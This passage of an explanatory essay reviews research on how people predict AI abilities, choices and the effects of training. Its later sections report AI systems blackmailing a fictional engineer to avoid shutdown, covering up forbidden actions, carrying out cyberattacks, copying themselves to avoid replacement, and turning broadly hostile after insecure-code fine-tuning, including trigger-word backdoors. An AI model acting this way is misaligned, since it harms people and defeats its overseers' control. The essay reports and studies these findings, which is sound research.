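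ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and how hard a problem was for people had almost no effect on whether ChatGPT solved it. People solved about 95% of the easiest tenth of the problems and 21% of the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT failed about a fifth at every level of difficulty.

Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict the results of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried ten problems themselves and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. They earned money for accurate forecasts. The researchers did not mention difficulty in the instructions, and they told people predicting ChatGPT nothing about human test-takers.

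The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But the forecasts fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, so people overrated ChatGPT on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Forecasts for a human fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, forecasts for a human fell about as gently as the forecasts for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have thought of ChatGPT as someone who is very good at math, rather than partly projecting human difficulty onto it.

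The forecasts explained 39% of the variation in human results and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. That comparison is a little unfair, because the human result was the share of people who solved a problem, while ChatGPT's was a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to predict. Still, 0.2% is very little. Always forecasting 82%, regardless of the problem, would have given an average Brier score of 0.148 (lower is better). If ChatGPT's true success rate was 82% throughout, the participants' average forecasts would have scored 0.154 on the easiest problems and 0.177 on the hardest. Projection therefore made forecasts somewhat worse.

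Assuming that AI struggles with the same problems as people would have worked better for Google's Bard than for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux found that Bard got roughly 65% of the problems right, and its success rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong. That is close to the decline participants had expected from ChatGPT. GPT-4, which they also tested, got roughly 95% right, with only a slight decline on harder problems. Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projection is a bias. For someone who knows little about an AI system, what they know about people may be a reasonable starting point.

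### Why easy failures matter so much to people

Projection also affects what people learn from an AI's answers. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people think of performance as depending on two things, the ability of whoever does the task and the difficulty of the task. People don't know how difficult a task is for an AI, so they mix in its difficulty for humans:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

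Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 for someone who doesn't project to 1 for someone who treats human and AI difficulty as the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student is either strong or weak, and that a teacher thinks both equally likely. A strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones. A weak student solves 85% and 20%. After seeing one answer, the teacher can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that the student is strong, and from that the chance that they will solve another hard problem:

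| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong | Chance of solving another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 12% | 26% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 27% | 34% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% | 47% |
| Success on a hard problem | 78% | 59% |

The teacher is right to react most strongly to easy failures and hard successes, because strong students rarely fail easy problems and weak ones rarely solve hard ones. But if ChatGPT is as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one, either failure should lower our estimate of its ability by the same amount. Someone who reasons like the teacher will then lose too much confidence after an easy failure and gain too much after a hard success.

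To see whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants forecast ChatGPT's result on one hard problem, showed them its answer to a different problem, and let them revise the forecast. Success on a hard problem raised the forecast by an estimated 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. People predicting a human's results showed the same pattern. Participants therefore reasoned like the teacher, but they gave more weight to hard successes than to easy failures.

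### Dividing work between people and AI

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people make better use of an AI when it seems less human. They presented the same AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and to others as a "black box", with instructions that made no reference to a human. This comes closer to a direct test of folk models than the experiments on belief and trust, because the researchers knew which choices were better.

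Participants saw 60 math problems, half of them at grade-school level and half at high-school level. They gave each problem either to a random person or to the AI, then learned whether their choice had solved it. Each success earned them three cents. At the end, they decided who should do ten more problems of each kind, for a larger bonus. People solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both, so the four possible decisions have these results:

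| Final decision | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| AI does everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI does the easy ones, people the hard ones | 66% | 23% | 44.5% |

The best decision is to split the work between people and the AI, but someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI wouldn't think so. If the AI beats people at hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and expect it to beat people at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore predicted that more people would give all the work to Morgan than to the black box.

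Participants were more likely to give the AI all the work with Morgan (34%) than with the black box (15%). Fewer made the best decision with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%), but even with Morgan, most learned to split the work correctly.

The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so each difference amounts to about eleven participants. The black box could plausibly have reduced the share of people who gave the AI everything by anywhere from 4 to 34 percentage points, and raised the share who made the best decision by 1 to 35 points. Dreyfuss and Raux had run an earlier version with 150 and 159 people. In that version too, fewer people gave the AI everything when it was a black box, but the share who made the best decision was no higher. The researchers think many participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so they labeled the problems by school level in the second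 version. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the first results. The evidence that the black box led to better decisions therefore comes from the smaller sample.

The black box also didn't improve results by much. Given the shares of people who made each decision, the expected success rate is about 67% for the Morgan group and 68% for the black-box group. The gain is small because giving the AI everything lowers the success rate by only 6 points compared with the best decision. The gain would be larger for tasks where the AI does much worse than people.

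Another possible explanation for the effect is that the black box simply lowered people's opinion of the AI. Before seeing any results, people expected Morgan to solve 89% of easy problems and the black box to solve 75%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 71% for Morgan and 61% for the black box, while the true figure was 66%. Both groups thought people solved about 70% of the easy problems, so on these problems Morgan looked about as good as a person and the black box looked clearly worse. Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen problems that made it tempting to rely on the AI too much, so anything that lowered people's opinion of it would have helped. With an AI that was better than people at everything, the black box might have led to worse decisions.

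Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial expectations, and the difference in how many people gave the AI everything stayed about the same. In the larger sample, people who expected Morgan to do well on easy problems also tended to expect it to do well on hard ones, but this link was much weaker for the black box. The effect probably comes partly from projection and partly from lower expectations.

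A black box is also not quite a tool, because people who use the tool model start from what a thing is for, and the label "black box" doesn't indicate a purpose. If the instructions had presented the AI as a math program, people might have expected it to be nearly perfect, like a calculator, and given it all the problems. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched a video presenting LLMs as tools trusted them more than people who watched one presenting them as companions. So Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment is some evidence that people decide better without the person model, but not that they would decide better with the tool model. It did not test the organization model.

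### Unreasonable answers to parents' questions

Outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the closest match to each question in a list of prepared ones and gives that question's staff-checked answer instead of writing a new one. When it fails, it often gives good advice on the wrong subject.

Some of these failures seem much stranger than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy may get advice on where in the car to install one, which is unhelpful but still about car seats. Another parent who asks the same question may get a recommendation for baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, the users had asked the same thing, and other parents rated the two answers as equally useless but one mistake as much more reasonable than the other.

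They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for half of the participants and unreasonable mistakes for the other half. Confidence in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes. When participants could choose between links to Dewey and to a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about 6 people (1.3%) who had seen unreasonable mistakes used Dewey, compared with about 15 (3.3%) of the others.

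A human adviser who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would be alarmingly confused. Dewey had only picked the wrong entry from its list, and users rated most of its answers as very useful. The tool model would have helped people here if they knew how Dewey worked. Someone who knew about the list could have predicted that Dewey would sometimes give sensible answers to questions nobody had asked, and would have seen both kinds of mistake as the same fault. But the researchers didn't test whether explaining this to parents would improve their predictions. They showed that users reacted strongly to unreasonable mistakes, but not that users learn nothing extra about Dewey from such mistakes.

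### Generalizing from one answer

Users of a general-purpose AI system can't try it on everything, so they generalize from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of people doing this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test questions on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

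For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers explain that someone who sees an AI answer a college physics question may expect it to manage elementary math, but will probably conclude nothing about Japanese literature. People would judge a physicist in much the same way. The changes were regular enough that a small language model could learn to predict when they would happen.

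This way of generalizing can make a more capable AI less useful. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two AI models that can both do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who tests the first model will probably use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. A user who sees the second solve multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects, and if they come up equally often, it will be wrong a third of the time.

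Vafa and colleagues found signs of this with real AI models. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes mattered a lot, so that people would use an AI only where they were very confident in it, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones. A few good answers from a large model had made people too confident about what else it could do. People could easily use both AI models in the calculus example if they generalized correctly, so the problem is a mismatch between the AI's abilities and people's expectations.

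Seeing more of an AI's work may not correct these expectations. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of LLMs reflect what they expected more than how the LLM performed. In one task, people rated how well they would do at reproducing a target image with a chatbot, then tried it and rated how well they had done. However, they were rating their own success with the chatbot, not forecasting what it can do.

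### Watching an AI land a spaceship

People can also try to predict whether an AI will succeed by watching it work. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, asked 119 students to land a spaceship between two flags in a video game. The students then watched the first half to three-quarters of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a human player, and guessed how each would end. The researchers chose the recordings so that both players succeeded 60% of the time.

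The students were right about the human 66% to 68% of the time and about the AI 58% to 59% of the time. Their predictions about the AI were better than a coin toss, but predicting "success" every time would have been correct for about 60% of its landings. Watching the AI therefore gave them no advantage over someone who knew only its success rate.

The AI had learned to play by trial and error, and its landings looked wrong to people. The human player usually steadied the ship above the flags before bringing it down, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide the ship along the ground until it was between them. A student who expected the AI to fly like a person would have thought many of its successful landings were going to fail.

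The half of the students who knew which player was the AI were as accurate as the half who didn't, so any different idea they had of how an AI would play didn't help them. They also wrongly thought they had predicted both players equally well. Students who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

This AI was a small network that had never learned from human behavior, so it's a hard case for the person model. An LLM has learned from human text and may go about a task in a way people recognize. The students also got no feedback between landings. In real life, they might soon have learned about the sliding by seeing how each landing ended.

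### Failures on easy questions in 2026

The AI systems in all these experiments are now old. Today's systems solve far harder problems but still fail at some things that people find simple. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

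The researchers wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five earlier models failed at least once in four tries. Four people then tried each question with only pen and paper, and the researchers dropped any that more than one person failed. They also wrote three close variants of each question, for example with different names or a different layout. This produced 136 families of four questions.

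The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while the human testers averaged 90.8% on the original questions. So even on questions the researchers chose because they were easy for people and difficult for AI, the best models were more accurate than a typical person.

The models scored lower on a stricter test, which required them to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed for 92.4% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for only 18.6%. People did not take this test, but a person with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would get all four right in a single round only 68% of the time. An AI that sometimes fails an easy question is therefore not obviously less reliable than a person.

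The bigger difference is in which questions people and AI models get wrong. Among the broad types of question, people did worst on math and reasoning, at 76% and 77% correct, and best on images, at 84%. The AI models averaged 98% on math and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower types, human and AI accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so ranking the types by how hard people find them would get the order for AI largely backwards. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest types. However, Kelly and colleagues picked questions to expose the models' weaknesses, so the correlation could be quite different for everyday tasks.

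Mistakes in seeing what was in an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More time to reason hardly helped with these mistakes. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its score on the stricter test from 97.5% to 55.1% for math, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for images. To predict whether an AI will fail an easy question, it therefore helps to know whether the question includes a picture and, if not, how much the model will reason before answering.

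A failure on one question is also a weaker sign of failure on similar questions than people might think. When one of the top twelve models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right on every try. Models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once, while the other three questions caused few problems. If the vending agent miscounts the cans in one photo of a shelf, the owner shouldn't conclude that it can't count cans, and switching to another company's model may not help with that photo.

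### Where human difficulty is still a guide

Other studies have found that human difficulty does help predict what AI can do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that questions that are easy for people are also easy for LLMs. But people could not count on larger and more heavily trained models to avoid mistakes at any level of difficulty. People may be right to expect an AI to do better on easier questions on average, but its answers to those questions still need checking.

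On medical exams, how hard a question is for students is a fairly weak predictor of how hard it is for AI models. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared the two on more than 3,200 questions from each of two exams. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.33, so the difficulty ranking for students accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ranking for AI models.

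For longer tasks, researchers often measure difficulty by how long the work takes a person. METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, summarizes an AI's programming skill by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but between 2 and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

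Task length also matters in office work, but less than one might expect. Taking mid-2024 as its starting point, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) estimated AI success rates on text-based tasks from many occupations at 67% for some of the shortest tasks and 44% for some of the longest, which would take a person many times longer.

Tasks that are short for a person can still be hard for an AI that has to operate a computer through its screen. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76% of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for AI agents. But of the tasks that would take less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the need to see and interact with what is on the screen, which fits the trouble that Kelly and colleagues' models had with images.

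How hard a task is for people therefore seems to predict AI performance best among tasks of the same kind, such as a short programming job and a long one. It is much less useful for comparing different kinds of task, especially if only one involves looking at something. The math problems show that it can fail within one subject too, at least for the older ChatGPT.

People can still judge what an AI will get right better than the AI can. In *SciPredict* (2026), LLMs tried to predict the results of scientific experiments and rated the difficulty of each prediction and their confidence in it. Their ratings were poor predictors of whether they would be right, but they did better on the experiments that human experts rated as easier to predict. An owner who wants to know whether the vending agent can reconcile a month of invoices would learn more from trying it on a week of invoices first than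 from asking it. Whether it can count the cans in a photo would need a separate test.

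## Predicting what AI will choose and how training will change it

Suppose a customer who picked the wrong snack asks the vending agent for a refund. The agent could easily grant or refuse it, so knowing the agent's abilities doesn't help the owner predict its choice. To predict a human shop assistant's choice, the owner would consider the assistant's character or what most people would do in that position. The owner can try both methods on an AI, but one works better than the other.

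### Guessing what an AI will choose

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well people predict an AI's choices when no answer is right for everyone. In January 2025, 300 US adults made nine decisions involving small amounts of real money, such as how much to bet or how much to give a stranger. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had faced the same decisions on behalf of a human user, as well as its average choice in a tenth decision they hadn't made themselves. The researchers showed them the chatbot's exact instructions and paid ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants didn't know which model it was.

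These are six of the decisions:

| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
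| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guessing two-thirds of the group's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

On all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On eight of them, participants correctly guessed which way GPT-4o would differ from people, but their average prediction covered only 8% to 20% of the gap between people's choices and GPT-4o's. On the remaining decision, the first bet, they guessed the wrong direction.

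Participants' predictions also leaned toward their own choices. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give 3 or 4 more. Participants might have been remembering their earlier answers, so He and colleagues looked at the tenth decision, how much of 200 tokens to give away. People who had been generous in the other giving decisions expected the AI to be generous here too, while the size of their bets was a much weaker predictor of what they expected. They seem to have attributed their own generosity to the AI, not just repeated a number.

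In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted what humans would choose. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but their predictions were much more accurate. For example, they expected 56% of people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did. Assuming that others are roughly like oneself works fairly well for predicting people, but it worked badly for GPT-4o. Participants who used AI more often were no better at predicting its choices.

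He and colleagues didn't ask participants how they pictured the AI, so the experiment doesn't test the person model as a whole. But it is good evidence against one simple version of the model, in which an AI chooses as an ordinary person would. A more careful user of the model would picture a particular character, such as a scrupulously fair assistant. That would explain why GPT-4o gave away about half of its tokens, but not why it defected nine times out of ten, since a fair assistant should also cooperate.

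The tool model doesn't do better overall. Someone who thought of GPT-4o as a program for getting its user the most tokens would have expected it to defect. They would also have expected it to be patient, and it was: it would wait an extra 30 days if that turned 150 tokens into about 175, while people wanted about 300. But they would have expected it to give strangers nothing, and to bet everything on both gambles, because both returned more than the stake on average. These forecasts would have been closer than the participants' average on three of the nine decisions and further off on six. On the organization model, different processes might handle betting and sharing. That would fit the odd mixture of choices, but it gives no reason to expect this particular one.

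Judging what an AI *should* do is different from predicting what it will do. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate various ways of splitting £10 were. They rated splits as less appropriate when an LLM made them on someone's behalf than when the person did, although the most common answers were the same. An owner could hold the vending agent to a stricter standard than they would an employee and still expect it to behave like one.

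He and colleagues also worked out what these mistakes might cost. Let b be the gap between the AI's choice and what would suit the average person, and θ the gap between what suits the average person and what suits this user. If b averages out to zero across decisions, the user's expected loss from letting the AI decide is

E[b²] + θ²

but a user who projects expects a loss of only

r² · E[b²] + (1 − ρ)² · θ²

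Here r is the share of the AI's difference from people that the user anticipates, and ρ is how much the user thinks the AI shares their tastes. With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, which are typical of the experiment, the user expects about 2% of the first part of the loss and 36% of the second, and so will let the AI decide too often.

This means that improving an AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner too busy to research prices sets them by habit and is usually off by 10 cents. The vending agent would be off by 21 cents, but the owner expects only half that error, 10.5 cents, and so keeps setting the prices. Then an update cuts the agent's error to 19 cents. The owner now expects an error of 9.5 cents and lets the agent set the prices, which are then off by 19 cents instead of 10.

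These results come from one old model, which answered without writing out any reasoning. He and colleagues expect that newer models' choices may match people's predictions more closely. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto AI is more likely to last, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same AI, and at most one of those predictions can be right.

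### Bad code and bad character

Training can change an AI's choices in ways that are even harder to foresee. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment to warn the user.

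The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave nasty answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave answers like these 20% of the time on eight selected questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

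They compared this model with three others:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code wasn't the cause.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same broad misbehavior. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it (for a security class, say), did not become broadly misaligned either.

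The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the reason for writing it changed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect of training depends on the intention the assistant seems to have in the training examples.

Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then trained a fresh copy on the numbers without the instruction. The numbers often had bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and the new copy became misaligned too. Other researchers trained models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

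The tool model would have predicted none of this. Someone who adjusts a machine to make one faulty part expects the other parts to stay the same. Betley and colleagues likewise call learning only the narrow task "the expected result". The organization model would have done little better, since bad work in the programming department doesn't usually make customer service give harmful advice. The person model at least gives a reason to worry, because someone who found out that an employee was secretly sabotaging customers' software would trust that employee less with everything else.

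But the trained models' misbehavior depended on the format, whereas a malicious person would be malicious in any format. The models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as code, which made the questions look more like the training examples, and some had seemed fine until the researchers asked for answers in this form. The number-trained models also behaved worst when the format of the question resembled the training data. Models could even learn to misbehave only when a certain word appeared in the message. This looks more like a machine responding to its settings, or a bad department that handles only certain paperwork, than like a person who has turned bad. An owner who tested the vending agent with ordinary questions might therefore miss a problem that appears when it fills in an order form.

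### Explaining the result and predicting it

Under the persona selection model, post-training selects a character that the LLM has learned to write. This offers a simple explanation of emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the trained answer. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, so training on such code makes worse characters more likely. The same reasoning applies when there is no malice. A model trained to use old-fashioned bird names later said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century.

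It also explains why asking for the insecure code removes the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when nobody has asked for a security flaw, a malicious character adds one 50% of the time and a helpful character 1% of the time. Each example of an unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asks for the flaw, both characters will nearly always supply it, so the odds hardly change.

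Developers can use this deliberately. If some of their training examples contain behavior they don't want to spread, they can change the request in those examples to ask for that behavior, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

These explanations came after the results were known. Marks and colleagues published theirs a year after Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment. They credit the basic idea to earlier writing, some of it from 2022, so the idea had been available for years before the discovery. Yet Betley and colleagues write that the discovery surprised even researchers in the field. If thinking of the assistant as a character made emergent misalignment easy to foresee, fewer of those researchers should have been surprised.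 Their surprise suggests that the explanation is much easier to find once the result is known, though some people may have foreseen it, and surprise is harder to score than a probability written down beforehand.

The effect of asking for the code comes slightly closer to being a prediction, because researchers wouldn't have run that comparison without some idea that the reason for the code might matter. Still, Betley and colleagues say their results led them to the idea about intentions. The comparison had already shown that inoculation prompting could work before other researchers developed it as a training method.

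Two later findings support the theory more strongly because they could have contradicted it. If the malicious character comes from pre-training, a model shouldn't need post-training to become misaligned in this way. Betley and colleagues trained a base model on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. They warn against relying on the exact rates, because an answer that contains harmful code can count either as the trained behavior or as something broader. In the second finding, researchers identified a pattern of activity inside misaligned versions of GPT-4o that could strengthen or weaken the misbehavior. Marks and colleagues point out that the same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

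Correct forecasts about untried training would be stronger evidence for the theory. A developer could prepare twenty new sets of narrow training examples and have two groups of people estimate the probability that each set will cause broader misbehavior. One group would ask "What sort of person would do this?" and the other "What function does this teach?" Knowing about emergent misalignment would help both groups, so the test would have to include sets for which the two questions lead to different predictions.

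### Teaching good behavior

If one kind of bad behavior can spread, perhaps good behavior can too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from doing things like blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests put the AI in charge of a task, gave it tools, and offered it an unethical way to succeed or protect itself. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

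The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This helped surprisingly little, though it helped more when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. The most effective training data for its size consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehavior |
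|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

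Training on situations like the tests improved the test scores but not the results of a separate, broader audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

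Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction about AIs behaving admirably. None of this material was aimed at blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The tool model correctly predicts that training on the tests mainly improves behavior on those tests. It does not predict that training on advice about other people's dilemmas, let alone on stories, would change what an agent does with its own tools. The organization model can explain why the problem arose. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, as if a company had given ethics training only to its customer service staff. But the same model wrongly predicts that further training in chats would not fix the agents.

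The person model does best here. People who learn why blackmail is wrong usually apply the lesson more widely than people who have only learned to pass a particular test. But Kutasov and colleagues were surprised by how well the advice worked and how little the 10,000 good examples did. They say they expected the documents about the constitution to work, partly because a detailed picture of Claude's character might let training on a few traits bring out the rest. This prediction is based on character, but they reported it with the result and had already seen the advice succeed.

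Some of their other results fit an author writing a character better than they fit a person, whose ethics don't usually change with their name. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats it as the start of a dramatic story and does what AIs do in such stories.

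However, this success came from experiments on fairly small models that are now old, and the tests covered only a few kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Marks and Olah, who proposed the persona selection model with Lindsey, also worked on the paper, so this isn't an independent test of the theory.

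Training against particular failures can fix more than those failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on larger models. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. So on these problems, trying many methods and measuring the results worked better than relying on experts' sense of what should work, whether or not that sense came from thinking about character.

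Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, but misbehavior has continued. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AIs on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to understand such behavior and to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. This suggests that Lindsey, who helped propose the persona selection model, doesn't think reasoning about character is enough to predict what training will do.

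These incidents don't contradict Kutasov and colleagues' results, since they say their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other situations.

Oddly, though, 6,000 examples of bad code broadly worsened a model's behavior, while Kutasov and colleagues' first 10,000 good examples helped little. This may be partly because bad behavior is more revealing. With the numbers used above, a helpful character writes safe code 99% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, so a safe example only halves the odds of malice, while an unsafe one multiplies them by 50. But this can't explain the whole difference, because twenty safe examples would still cut the odds by a factor of more than 800,000.

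A more serious problem is a character who behaves well in every situation used in training and badly in others. In training, this character answers exactly as a good one would, so more examples of the same kind can't make it less probable. Only examples from new kinds of situations, or examples that give reasons which apply elsewhere, can do that. This would explain why advice and stories helped, but it is another explanation after the fact. Because of this problem, knowing that training made a model kind in chats isn't enough to predict how it will run a shop.

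### What an AI says it would do

The simplest way to learn about someone's character is to ask. Many safety tests do this with AI, describing a situation and asking the model what it would do or which option is right. In one example, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to a questionnaire tell us little about what it will do as an agent. A questionnaire contains a short description that makes the moral issue obvious and usually a few ready-made options, whereas an agent has to find the issue for itself and can respond in countless ways. Their example is a model that might secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads an explanation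 of the situation and the question "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?" As an agent, it sees a stream of text that includes messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions tomorrow's new model in passing.

An agent also acts over many steps, each of which may look harmless by itself, and the scaffolding around the model changes how it makes decisions. A questionnaire can predict the agent's behavior only if these differences don't matter much.

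Some evidence suggests that how a model responds in a chat can differ from what it does as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not when it acted as an agent. Models also change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, so at least some of those answers must be wrong about what the model would do.

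Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's other evidence is less relevant. For example, they cite a mathematical puzzle on which extra software raised a model's success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that agents can do more than plain LLMs, not that they choose differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how large the gap generally is.

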